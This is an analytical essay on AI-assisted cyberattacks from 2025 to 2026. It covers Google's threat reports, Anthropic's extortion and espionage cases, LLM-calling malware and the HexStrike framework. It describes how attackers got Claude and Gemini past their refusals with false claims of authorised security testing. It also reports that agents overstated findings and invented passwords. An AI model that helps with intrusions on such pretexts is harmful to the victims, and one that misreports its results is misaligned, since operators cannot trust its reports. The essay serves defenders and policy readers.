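# Google's August 2026 warning about hackers, AI and critical infrastructure

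## The August 2026 warning and the background to it

In August 2026 Sandra Joyce, the head of Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), warned that malicious hackers want to misuse legitimate hacking tools to disrupt factories, hospitals and power grids. GTIG tracks hackers and publishes reports on them. Security professionals use these tools to break into a computer system with its owner's consent, so that the owner can fix the weak points before a criminal or a foreign intelligence service finds them. The tools are much older than today's AI, but language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Google's Gemini, can now run some of them with little human help.

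OpenAI and Anthropic raised similar alarms, reporting that hostile states and criminals use their models to write attack code and do research. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. On 27 August, both companies joined more than 100 others in an open letter urging governments and technology firms to act (Sabin, *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*, 2026). These warnings concern people who misuse AI, not the 2026 incidents in which AI companies' own test agents broke into outside systems. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley's AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off for Cybercriminals* draws the same distinction.

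Neither of the two dated accounts of Joyce's remarks from that month mentions factories, hospitals or power grids, so it is safest to treat the warning as a paraphrase. It is about what hackers want, which is a weaker claim than one about what they have managed to do. Joyce had already spoken to Congress on 4 June, at a hearing on AI and critical infrastructure, but the written *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (2026) does not mention those targets either.

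### A calmer interview in the same month

The two August accounts appear to describe the same interview, in which Joyce sounded much less alarmed. The Turkish newspaper Sabah published *Google tehdit istihbaratı başkanı* (2026) on 8 August. *Google Security Chief* (2026), an unsigned article in English on a German website, followed on 11 August. Neither identifies the outlet that first published her remarks, so the direct quotations may have been translated once or twice. The accounts also differ in small ways. For example, the Turkish article reports that criminals have used AI for about eight years, while the English one reports that Joyce's team has been tracking such use for about that long.

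They agree on the main points. Joyce said that for a long time attackers mostly used AI for social engineering, which means tricking people, for instance with fake images. Later the models became a usable source of technical knowledge about hacking, and attackers tried to get that knowledge from Gemini. It was already clear then that an AI system able to act on such knowledge by itself could become a serious threat, and she thinks the era of such systems has now begun. But defenders benefit from the same technology. Automated analysis is particularly well suited to searching software for unknown flaws, and Joyce pointed to "plenty of evidence" that people are finding more zero-days than ever. These are flaws that the software's maker does not know about, so no fix exists when someone first uses them. She said AI does security more good than harm.

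This argument looks weakest in its assumption that more discoveries bring more safety. A discovery protects people only if the finder reports it, the maker repairs it and the customers install the repair. Sabah added that reports have flooded bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and that many firms are struggling to keep their systems up to date. Daniel Fabian runs Google's red teams, the employees who attack the company's own systems as a real intruder would. In *The Evolving Role of the Red Team*, published on 13 August, Fabian (2026) cited the growth in bug-bounty reports as evidence that less skilled attackers can now obtain abilities that only elite groups used to have.

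Both readings could be right, since people who can find flaws for a reward can also find them for an attack. Neither Fabian nor the accounts of the interview give a count. Joyce told Congress in June that attackers "may have the initiative in the short term", so her optimism seems to be about the longer run.

Her advice not to panic also applied only to people who are not security officers and whom serious attackers have not singled out. That excludes the staff who run a hospital's network or a power company's control room, who are the people the warning about factories, hospitals and power grids concerns. Even with this condition, the advice is a little too broad, because a hospital can suffer a serious attack without being singled out. Fabian described criminal groups that already attack indiscriminately and gave healthcare organisations as an example of their vulnerable targets.

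### How an intrusion works

An intrusion has several stages, and AI may help with some but not others. In a hypothetical attack on a hospital group, the attackers would begin with reconnaissance, finding out which of the group's computers face the internet, what software those computers run and who works there. They would then seek initial access to the group's systems, perhaps by tricking an employee into giving up a password, buying access from a criminal who specialises in obtaining it, or using a flaw in the software.

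The attackers move from the first computer to others, collecting passwords and permissions on the way. Security staff call this lateral movement. Their final step may be to copy patient records or install ransomware, which locks data or systems so that the attackers can demand payment.

When a company reports that hackers "used AI", the phrase can mean anything from translating a message to running most of the operation. If hackers use a model to write a convincing email to a nurse, for example, it has helped them with initial access but not yet with the rest of the attack.

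Defenders can still catch an intruder and limit the damage in the time between the foothold and the final goal. Fabian argued that this time is shrinking rapidly. Software that can read a network's documentation and spot passwords employees have left on a disk may finish the attack before a human analyst has looked at the alarm.

**Vulnerabilities and exploits.** A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something forbidden. An exploit is the code or method that uses it. According to Joyce, exploits are the most common way attackers get in, among the intrusions Google observes. Once a software maker learns of a flaw, it can publish a fix, or patch, but attackers can study the patch to find the flaw. Customers then have to install the patch before attackers use the flaw against them. Until they do, a well-known flaw is as dangerous to them as a zero-day, and probably more so, since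 many more attackers know about it.

Hospitals and factories tend to be slow to install updates because doing so can mean taking a machine out of service. In an interview that ChannelLife US published in April 2026, Joyce said that organisations with poor patching would have "a real problem" as tools for finding vulnerabilities improve. The article described the immediate danger as the spread of skills, and did not suggest that any attacker could already launch a fully automated attack.

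Security-testing tools serve both defenders and attackers because the technical work is the same. A program that lists a network's weak points produces the same list for a hospital's own testers as for a ransomware gang, and it usually cannot detect that only the testers have permission. Making the tools less realistic would not solve this, because a test that leaves out what real attackers do gives the hospital false confidence.

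**Agents and harnesses.** An AI agent is a language model with a goal and a set of tools. While an ordinary chatbot stops after answering a question, an agent chooses its next step from the results of the last. If a scan turns up an old web server, for example, the agent can look up that server's known flaws and test for them without a person typing each instruction. The software that runs the model in a loop and supplies it with tools, memory and instructions is called a harness.

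The harness can matter as much as the model. Joyce told Congress that attackers do not need a breakthrough model and have found vulnerabilities by pairing less sophisticated models with a purpose-built harness. If he is right, keeping the most powerful models away from criminals would help less than one might hope. Fabian forecast that within six to twelve months, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's monitoring, would match the hacking abilities of August 2026's leading models.

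An agentic attack framework combines one or more agents with security-testing tools and can carry out several stages of an intrusion with little human direction. Defenders build these frameworks too. Fabian advised red teams to automate their exercises with separate modules for reconnaissance, initial access and lateral movement, and then to connect the modules to simulate a complete attack. The advice is sensible, but criminals would want the same kind of system. By 30 October, when it published *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), Google was giving companies guidance on intrusions by attackers who use such frameworks.

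### Office computers and physical machines

Factories, hospitals and power grids depend on two kinds of computing. Information technology (IT) handles tasks such as email, records and billing. Operational technology (OT) controls physical equipment, such as turbines, pumps and production lines. When people hear "an attack on the power grid", they usually picture an attack on OT.

An attack on IT can still stop physical work. A hospital that cannot open its patient records may have to postpone operations, and a manufacturer that has lost its ordering system may halt a working production line. To make a pump or turbine malfunction, an intruder generally has to cross from the office network into the control network, if the two are separate, and then understand the equipment well enough to produce the effect they want. Evidence that AI speeds up break-ins to office networks therefore supports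 a warning about hospitals fairly directly, but one about power grids only partly.

Attackers' incentives also suggest that AI agents will reach hospitals, through ordinary ransomware, before they reach the control systems of a well-defended grid. Fabian argued that attackers who run highly targeted operations hesitate to hand important steps to an unpredictable agent, because a clumsy move could expose them and make them lose expensive tools or hard-won access. Ransomware groups care about volume and speed and can tolerate some mistakes.

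Fabian's argument is about motives, though, and covers only agents. Attackers can also use a model to write code that they then run themselves. According to *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks* in the AI Safety Newsletter, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned on 19 August that hackers were using AI-generated code against computing components common in water systems, energy generation and chemical plants. That brings AI-assisted attacks much closer to OT than Fabian's argument alone would suggest.

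### How Google learns what attackers do with AI

GTIG is part of Google Cloud and works with Mandiant, the incident-response business Google acquired in 2022. Joyce joined Google after the acquisition. Her biography for the RSA Conference, a security-industry event, lists 26 years of experience in intelligence and describes her as a retired US Air Force Reserve officer. In the May 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), Google's regular report on attackers' use of AI, the group said it drew on Mandiant's investigations, Gemini and its own research.

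Google gets its most direct view of what attackers ask AI to do from accounts on its own models. If someone uses Gemini to work on an exploit, Google may be able to see the requests and the answers, and can then block the account or strengthen the model's safeguards. But the records will seldom show whether the code worked or whether anyone ran it against a real target, and an attacker who gets a refusal can switch to another model. Google cannot see requests made to a rival's model or to an open-weight model on a criminal's own computer. If Fabian's forecast about open-weight models is right, Google's records will cover a shrinking share of attackers' use of AI.

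Mandiant investigates attacks that have already reached a victim, and its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) records more than 500,000 hours of this work in 2025. These investigations are the best evidence of actual harm, and of whether an intruder got from office computers to physical equipment. But the traces on a victim's network often look the same whether a person or a model chose the commands. Great speed may suggest an agent, but conventional automation is fast too. Mandiant also sees mainly the victims who call it in, and a small water utility may never do so.

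A third source is malware, which analysts can take apart to find out what it can do. Sometimes the role of AI is plain, as with the malware that Mandiant described as querying a language model while it runs to evade detection. The signs are much less certain when a model only helped write the code. A sample may also be an experiment that its author never used on anyone.

Attackers sometimes leave one of their own servers open to the internet. These servers can be especially informative because they may hold the attackers' tools, instructions and stolen data together. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, described such a case from November 2026, in which Google's researchers found an AI-powered hacking system and data stolen from victims on an exposed server. This is strong evidence that the operator was attacking real organisations. It is weaker evidence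 about the AI's role, because the stolen data does not by itself show which tool stole it, and Google did not disclose how many organisations the operator had successfully attacked with the system.

A case is most convincing when these sources support each other, for example when traces on a victim's network match a tool on an attacker's server. In August 2026 Google seems to have had few such cases involving agents. Fabian wrote that concrete intelligence on what attackers were building was "currently limited", and that defenders had a short time to prepare before adversaries made full use of their own agents. That is more cautious than Joyce's view, in the interview, that the era of autonomous threats had already begun. They may have meant different things, since an era can begin with a few cases, but anyone who quotes Joyce's line from that month should probably quote Fabian's as well.

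Google also sells protection against the threats that GTIG describes. The May report had a "Get a Demo" link near the top. Several paragraphs of Joyce's testimony to Congress described Google's four-step defence framework and CodeMender, its AI agent for repairing software. GTIG published the November edition of its Threat Tracker on the 16th, and Google announced it in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which presented the findings together with a product, Google AI Threat Defense.

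Google has commercial reasons both to exaggerate the threat from AI and to play it down, so its interests alone do not show that it is exaggerating. Its security business benefits from the message that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived", and its AI business benefits from the message that "AI does more good than harm". These interests affect the slogans more than the specific findings. The harder problem is that outsiders cannot inspect Gemini's records or Mandiant's client files, so they depend on Google's description of both. Independent support has to come from organisations that see other victims, as CISA does, or other models, as Anthropic does.

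## 2025: from help with routine work to a spying campaign run largely by an AI agent

At the start of 2025, GTIG believed that AI was saving attackers time but not giving them new abilities. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), published that January, examined what known government-backed hackers had typed into Gemini. It found groups from more than 20 countries, including over 20 Chinese groups, over ten Iranian, nine North Korean and three Russian.

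Most of the hackers' requests were for ordinary help with broken code, error messages, translations and publicly known software flaws. Google compared the Chinese groups' requests to those of an IT administrator, although many seemed aimed at getting deeper into networks the groups had already entered. Iranian groups used Gemini most, and one of them, which analysts call APT42, accounted for over 30% of the Iranian use. APT42 used it to research known flaws and write phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files.

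Google found that North Korean groups had asked Gemini about operational technology, industrial networks and power plants in South Korea, including the plants' locations and security. Gemini's answers contained public facts that were easy to find online. Google did not connect the questions to an attack on a power plant.

Google compared the value of AI for skilled hackers to that of Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, two security-testing tools that criminals also use. Less skilled hackers could use AI to learn and to build tools faster. Attackers who tried to get around Gemini's safeguards mostly pasted in tricks that other people had published. These attempts failed, and one group gave up after a refusal.

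In TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, researchers at the security firms SentinelOne and Check Point said Google's findings matched their own. But Alex Delamotte of SentinelOne cautioned that attackers can get a lot of help from code that is not malicious in itself. A model that refuses to write ransomware may still write a harmless-looking program that reads a computer's activity logs, which an intruder can also use.

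The study covered only Gemini use during 2024 by hackers Google had already identified. Google suggested that the Russian groups might be using Russian models or running models on their own machines to avoid being watched, so the low Russian figure is a poor measure of how much AI they used. For ordinary criminals, Google relied mainly on advertisements in underground forums and media reports.

### Malware that calls a language model

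In its November 2025 Threat Tracker, Google wrote that attackers were no longer using AI only to be more productive and had begun "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations".

Ordinary malware contains instructions written in advance. Once a security company has a copy, its software can look for the same instructions on other computers. Malware that calls a language model contains a request in plain language instead. When it runs, it typically sends the request to a model over the internet and carries out the commands it receives. A scanner that looks for known malicious commands will not find them in the file, and the model may word them differently each time.

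This design has drawbacks for the attacker. The malware usually needs an internet connection, which should make it awkward to use in a plant whose control network is cut off from the internet, though not every plant's is. It also usually needs an account with whoever hosts the model, and the host can close that account. Nobody checks the model's answer before the malware acts on it, so a bad answer can ruin the attack.

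Google listed five families of malware with what it called novel AI capabilities.

| Family | What it does | Part played by AI | Status in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Collects documents and details of the computer | A model writes the commands during the attack | Seen in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Steals software developers' access credentials | AI tools already on the victim's computer search for more secrets | Seen in operations |
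| FRUITSHELL | Gives an attacker remote control of a computer | Contains text meant to get past AI-based security software | Seen in operations |
| PROMPTFLUX | Installs itself and tries to spread to other drives | Gemini rewrites the malware's code to avoid detection | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Ransomware | A model writes the scripts that search, steal and encrypt files | Experimental |

PROMPTSTEAL is the best evidence for Google's claim. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used it against Ukraine, and Ukraine's computer emergency team reported the same malware under another name. The malware posed as an image generator. While the victim used it, the program requested commands from an open-weight model on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and ran them. Google said this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in live operations.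 But the commands only gathered system information and copied documents, and a competent programmer could have written them in advance. The model probably made the malware harder to recognise, and probably didn't enable it to do anything new.

The other examples on the list are weaker. FRUITSHELL does not appear to call a model. PROMPTFLUX could not break into a victim's computer or network, and its author had disabled the self-rewriting function in at least one version. Tony Gee, a specialist interviewed by Assured Intelligence (2025), thought Gemini did not know how to evade antivirus software, so "PromptFlux doesn't work". Researchers at NYU built PROMPTLOCK as a proof of concept, and the security firm ESET at first mistook it for an active threat, according to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*.

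That leaves PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT as the two families that used a model in real operations, and more than half of the leading antivirus scanners could already detect QUIETVAULT. By Google's descriptions, only PROMPTFLUX was meant to rewrite its own code, but the summary of the news article *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* (Geller, 2025) made the change sound larger, describing at least five families that use AI to reinvent themselves. Joyce was more careful than her group's report, writing that attackers were "experimenting with deploying" such malware.

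Much of the November report repeated January's conclusion. Google said several state groups were using Gemini much as before, which made their work faster but gave them no new abilities. One difference was that attackers sometimes got help Gemini had first refused after they gave it a false but innocent-sounding explanation. An Iranian group's use of Gemini backfired when it gave the chatbot a program containing the address of its own control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the group's campaign.

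### The data-extortion campaign disclosed in August

In both of Google's reports, people still ran the intrusions. The *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described an extortionist who left much more of the work to an agent. The extortionist used Claude Code, a programming agent that can write software and run commands on a computer.

The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. In its shorter announcement, Anthropic said only that the criminal "targeted" them. Neither document gives the number of successful break-ins, but Anthropic described data stolen from a defence contractor, a financial institution and more than one healthcare provider, so at least four succeeded.

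The criminal gave Claude standing instructions that listed preferred methods and falsely claimed the work was authorised security testing. Claude then scanned thousands of the connections that employees use to reach company networks from outside, collected passwords and helped the criminal move through the networks. It also disguised malicious programs, sorted the stolen data and chose what to take. The criminal threatened to publish the victims' files instead of locking them. Claude studied the victims' finances to set the ransom and wrote ransom notes demanding roughly $75,000 to $500,000. Anthropic did not report whether anyone paid.

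Anthropic mentioned few mistakes by the model. When some of Claude's early attempts to hide malicious programs from security software failed, it supplied new ones. Anthropic did not mention invented passwords or false discoveries, which were common in the campaign it disclosed three months later. It seems likely that Claude made such errors in the August case too, and that Anthropic left them out or did not look for them.

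Anthropic also changed its account of how much the human did. Jacob Klein, the head of its threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. In November, when Anthropic contrasted the case with a more automated one, it wrote that humans had been "very much still in the loop". The second description is more believable, given how much guidance the criminal wrote.

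The case showed that an agent could help one person steal patient data from several organisations. Anthropic did not report that any of them had to stop treating patients. The August report also described a case closer to that danger, in which a UK seller who seemed unable to write working encryption without Claude offered ransomware to other criminals for $400 to $1,200.

The same report contained the year's most direct case involving critical infrastructure. Over nine months, an apparently Chinese attacker used Claude as an adviser and programmer against targets in Vietnam, and seems to have broken into major telecommunications providers, government databases and systems for managing agriculture. Anthropic thought the attacker was probably trying to gather intelligence, and reported no attempt to disrupt a service. The announcement was more cautious about the result too, referring to "an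 attempt to compromise" telecommunications infrastructure.

### The spying campaign disclosed in November

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign that it attributed, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It described the case on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

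Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions". VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's AI was jailbroken to become a weapon* put the number at four, which would be about 13% of the targets. Some coverage mistakenly described the targets as victims. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, for example, opened by saying that the group had breached at least 30 organisations.

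The attackers built a framework around Claude Code. A person entered a target, and the framework divided the operation into technical tasks, gave them to several copies of Claude and tracked the results. The attackers also connected Claude to ordinary security-testing tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. As in the extortion case, they told Claude that the work was defensive testing for a legitimate security company.

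Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for flaws and wrote exploits. After a person gave approval, it used the exploits, gathered passwords, tried them on other systems and searched databases for valuable information. It also documented the operation so that other people could take over. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, preparing the break-in and carrying it out, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and giving approval.

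People still made the most important decisions. They chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. Anthropic estimated in a blog post that each campaign had perhaps four to six such decision points.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. For example, it reported finding passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which used up some of the time the agent had saved. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

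Such errors would matter more in a control room, where they could cause unintended damage, but the campaign did not test this. The attackers aimed to collect information. Their targets included chemical manufacturers, but the victims Anthropic described were technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic published nothing to suggest that Claude reached industrial equipment.

### The dispute over the November case

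The announcement drew immediate criticism. Within a day, Anthropic had to correct one error. Its blog post had said that the AI made thousands of requests per second, when it had actually made thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". That is still faster than a person can work, but much slower than the post had claimed.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report had no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as the internet addresses of an attacker's servers or the digital fingerprints of malicious files, that other organisations can search for in their own networks. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared them with technology firms, research labs and other partners but did not want to make them public.

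This is only a partial answer, because a company outside those private circles could not use the report to find out whether the group had attacked it. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* contrasted Anthropic's report with an October 2025 report by the security firm Volexity, which did publish indicators for a suspected Chinese group. Volexity inferred from that group's pace, the variety of its campaigns and some nonsensical decisions that it was using language models.

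Even so, indicators alone would not have shown how much Claude did. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, asked for examples of the prompts and code, and for details of where the model failed and how often people stepped in. Without these, she wrote, outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which ones standard tools could have done anyway.

Beaumont also objected that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things" that defenders could already detect. Anthropic had acknowledged the common tools in its report, but saw them as a reason for more concern, because if one group can run a large campaign by connecting a model to free software, others can copy it without inventing anything. Both points are right. The campaign used few new techniques, but it suggested that defenders might soon face many more attacks of the same kind.

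Dan Tentler, the founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get such cooperation from a model. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, he asked why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time. He seems to misread Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90%, which is the share of the work that Claude did. The company did not say how often Claude refused.

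Anthropic's blog post called the case a large-scale attack "executed without substantial human intervention", but Klein described a larger human role. He said people built the framework, which was the hardest part. Claude could not move on from reconnaissance until a person had reviewed its results. Klein thought the work would have taken a team of about ten without Claude, but said "you still need a human operator".

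The full report applied the percentage to tactical work, which would leave out the building of the framework, whereas the blog post applied it to the whole campaign. The report's narrower claim is easier to defend. The US House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called the operation "AI-assisted, partially autonomous", which is a better label than Anthropic's. Logan Graham of Anthropic testified at the resulting hearing on 17 December.

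Klein said the attackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and that the targets fitted the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. He said there was other evidence of who was behind the campaign, but that he could not disclose it. China's Foreign Ministry responded that the country does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

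Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese spies would use a closely monitored American model when they could build something in private. She suggested that they wanted Washington to notice. This is possible, but Google's January figures show that more than 20 Chinese state-backed groups had already used Gemini, which makes the choice look less strange. The spies may have preferred the tool that worked best and accepted the risk of losing an account.

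Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Meta developed open-weight models, so it had its own interest in that argument. Anthropic stood to gain from the story too, because it urged security teams in its report to use AI for defence. But Anthropic also admitted that its safeguards had failed for a time and that its model had made things up, which a company writing pure advertising would probably have left out.

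### What a careful reader could believe at the end of 2025

It was reasonable to believe that an AI agent had done most of the hands-on work in at least one real spying campaign. Anthropic could see the agent's activity directly, and critics mostly questioned the case's importance and complained about the lack of detail, rather than denying that the campaign had happened. The exact percentage deserved less trust because only Anthropic, which published it, could check it.

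Such cases were still unusual. In its February 2026 report on late 2025, Google wrote that language models had become "essential tools" for government-backed hackers, but the uses it listed were technical research, choosing targets and writing phishing lures. Its findings a year earlier were similar. A company planning its defences for 2026 had more reason to expect better phishing and faster versions of familiar attacks than an agent carrying out attacks alone.

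There was much less evidence of physical disruption. North Korean groups had asked about power plants, and a suspected Chinese attacker had apparently broken into Vietnamese telecommunications companies with Claude's help. Neither case involved an AI system taking control of industrial equipment. The danger to hospitals was easier to demonstrate, because a criminal using an AI agent had already stolen patient data from healthcare providers, and ransomware written with AI was on sale.

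Most criminals lacked the skill to build a framework like the one in the November case, but that offered protection only until someone else built one and gave it away. HexStrike, a free package that connects language models to security-testing tools, was already in circulation.

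## August 2025 to April 2026: security-testing tools joined to language models

Criminals can usually misuse a legitimate hacking tool without changing it. They download the program that a hospital's security testers use, or find a pirated copy, and run it against a network without the owner's permission. HexStrike lets a language model operate many such programs, but criminals and government hackers were using testers' software long before HexStrike existed.

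The programmer Benjamin Delpy released Mimikatz in 2011 to show how easily an intruder could pull passwords out of a Windows computer's memory. In 2017 Russian military hackers built a version of it into NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine and shut port terminals run by the shipping company Maersk. Cobalt Strike is a commercial product that imitates a skilled intruder. Its maker vets customers, but attackers use it anyway, often in "cracked" copies with the licence check removed.

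These tools appeal to attackers because professionals maintain them and they cost little or nothing. They also make attackers harder to identify. When testers, gangs and spies all use the same program, investigators cannot tell who put it on a victim's computer just by finding it there.

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes a Russian-speaking criminal, or a small group, who broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. Firewalls control the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. The attacker got in by using weak and reused passwords, not flaws in the firewalls, and then explored the networks behind them with free testing tools, including Mimikatz. AWS warned that finding such tools may not even tell defenders that an attack has happened.

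The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write scripts and plans, and once gave a model the full layout of a victim's network, with working passwords, and asked how to get further in. The plans were technically accurate, but the attacker could not adapt them when conditions differed, and mostly failed against systems with up-to-date software. AWS also saw attempts to reach backup servers, which ransomware gangs often disable first so that victims cannot restore their files. Such attacks threaten any hospital with a badly protected firewall, although this attacker did not seem to choose victims by industry.

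### HexStrike and the tool-use loop

HexStrike connects a language model directly to security-testing tools. Someone who only asks a chatbot for advice still has to run those tools by hand. HexStrike's developer, Muhammad Osama, put the project on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2025, according to the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms. Version 6.0, the one that attracted attention, came out in August. By January 2026, more than 6,100 GitHub users had bookmarked the project and nearly 1,400 had made their own copies, though neither number measures how many people ran it.

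HexStrike relies on a separate language model, such as Claude or GPT, which the user connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic created for linking models to other software. HexStrike gives the model a list of testing programs. The model chooses one and supplies details such as the target's address, and HexStrike runs the program and returns the output. The model uses the output to choose the next program, and this continues until it judges the task complete, finds nothing else to try, or is stopped by the user.

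This loop saves the user from learning each program's commands, copying results between programs and keeping notes by hand. It also cuts out waiting. *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026), an account of an interview with Joyce, reports that attackers could once spend days or weeks exploring a network, and used to pause during an operation to research the next step or ask for help. Some now ask an AI system instead.

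HexStrike can only scan computers it can reach, so a power plant's control network with no outside connection stays out of range until an attacker gets a foothold inside. Someone also has to judge which computers belong to the target and whether a reported flaw is real.

Attackers also have trouble staying hidden, because scanning a network and retrying failed attempts creates many records that defenders can notice. How much these records help depends on how fast defenders react. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* that by December 2026, Amazon executives were warning that attackers could move quickly and blend in even when their tools left recognisable traces.

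HexStrike is also less impressive in use than its description suggests. Debatty (2026) tried it that September and called the results "inconclusive" in *Experimenting with AI driven pentesting*. The documentation listed 127 tools, not 150, and 73 of them were available on the test machine. HexStrike gave some programs the wrong commands, so they failed or scanned systems outside the agreed target. Tests of anything larger than a toy website timed out.

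Nobody had updated HexStrike's code for almost a year by then, so it may have worked better when it was new. Some of the timeouts also came from the separate program that Debatty used to connect the model. The stray scans are mostly a nuisance in an office, but in a factory they could crash an old controller whose makers never expected such traffic. The programs that Debatty installed for HexStrike deal with networks, websites, passwords, software analysis and cloud services, and none is made specifically for industrial equipment.

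The number of tools in a framework is a poor guide to the danger it poses. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open-source frameworks of this general kind against practice targets. Two ordinary AI coding agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, scored 72 and 69 with only simple instructions, better than most of the specialised frameworks. When the researchers removed tools from one framework, CyberStrikeAI, its score barely changed, because the model wrote its own small programs to fill the gaps.

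Peng and colleagues also found that eight of the 13 frameworks had, at least once, falsely reported finding the text hidden in each practice target as proof of a successful break-in. In tests that required combining several flaws, only about one attempt in six succeeded. These failure rates have probably fallen, since the main experiments used a DeepSeek model that newer models have surpassed. The result about the number of tools should hold for longer, because better models need ready-made tools even less.

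### The Citrix claims

A report by the security firm Check Point made HexStrike widely known in early September 2025. On 26 August the software company Citrix had disclosed three serious flaws in NetScaler, equipment that many organisations use to manage connections to their networks. Within 12 hours, people on criminal forums were discussing how to use HexStrike to find and attack vulnerable devices. One claimed to have succeeded, and others offered lists of apparently vulnerable devices for sale.

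This is evidence that criminals were interested in HexStrike, and probably that some had used it for scanning. It is weak evidence of break-ins, because criminals on forums exaggerate, especially when they have something to sell. Attackers were also exploiting the most serious flaw before Citrix disclosed it, so they did not need HexStrike to exploit it.

Check Point was inconsistent about what the criminals had achieved. In its summary, it wrote that they claimed to cut exploitation from days to less than ten minutes. It later wrote that a task of days or weeks could be "initiated" in under ten minutes, a much smaller achievement. It also called the 150 testing programs "AI agents", although HexStrike had only about a dozen agents and the rest were conventional tools.

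The claim became stronger as others repeated it. SC Media's *HexStrike AI pentesting framework abused to exploit Citrix vulnerabilities* (2025) opened by presenting the exploitation as fact, then described forum discussions. iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* had a similar headline but added that nobody had yet independently tested HexStrike. iTnews journalists connected HexStrike to Claude and used it to collect information about websites, which shows that the basic loop worked, but not that HexStrike could break into a NetScaler device.

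### Google's February 2026 report

GTIG's report on the last quarter of 2025, published on 12 February 2026, gave better evidence of interest from a government-backed group. Google reported that APT31, a hacking group based in China, had told Gemini to act as a cybersecurity expert, analyse vulnerabilities and write testing plans. In one case the group posed as a security researcher trying out HexStrike.

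The hackers asked Gemini about three kinds of attack on specific targets in the United States: running their own code on someone else's server, getting past the filter that protects a website, and tricking a website into passing commands to its database. They wanted it to analyse test results as well as techniques, which suggests they had already probed at least one target. Google did not name the targets or report a successful break-in, so the case does not show whether American infrastructure was in danger.

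It is also unclear whether APT31 ran HexStrike. Google called the scenario fabricated, and the trial may have been part of the cover story. Joyce confirmed in April that Google had seen attackers use HexStrike, which makes a real trial by APT31 plausible but doesn't prove it.

Google disabled the accounts and other assets linked to the activity. It also used what it learned to strengthen Gemini and its classifiers, the separate programs that look for misuse. The activity had triggered Gemini's safeguards, but Google did not say which requests Gemini refused. People posing as security testers are hard to stop because real testers would ask many of the same questions, and Gemini cannot check whether the target's owner has agreed to the test.

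The report also describes more ordinary ways AI helps attackers use testing tools. Hackers probably from APT41, another China-based group, gave Gemini the instruction pages of open-source tools and asked for explanations and examples. A criminal service called Xanthorox was advertised as a custom, privately hosted AI for hacking, but Google found that it ran on commercial models, including Gemini, joined to HexStrike and other free software. Google shut down the accounts it could identify. Xanthorox's dependence on those accounts was a weakness, but criminals can also buy stolen access keys and use a model at someone else's expense.

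Ilia Kolochenko, the head of the security company ImmuniWeb, dismissed the report as "poorly orchestrated PR" for Google's AI. In SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026), he accepted that AI can speed up simple tasks, but not that it can carry out a whole sophisticated attack. His criticism fits some of the headlines better than the report, which had not claimed that AI could carry out such an attack. GTIG wrote that it had not yet seen government-backed hackers gain abilities that fundamentally changed the threat, and that attackers were only beginning to show interest in agents.

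If anything, GTIG's description of agents looks too cautious, given that Anthropic had disclosed a spying campaign three months earlier in which Claude did most of the hands-on work. GTIG was most likely describing only what it had seen itself.

### Joyce's assessment in April 2026

By late April, Joyce thought that attackers were experimenting with open-source tools, such as HexStrike, that combined many AI-enabled functions. But Mitchell reported that Google had not yet widely seen fully agentic attacks on a mass scale. Some of the work still required technical understanding.

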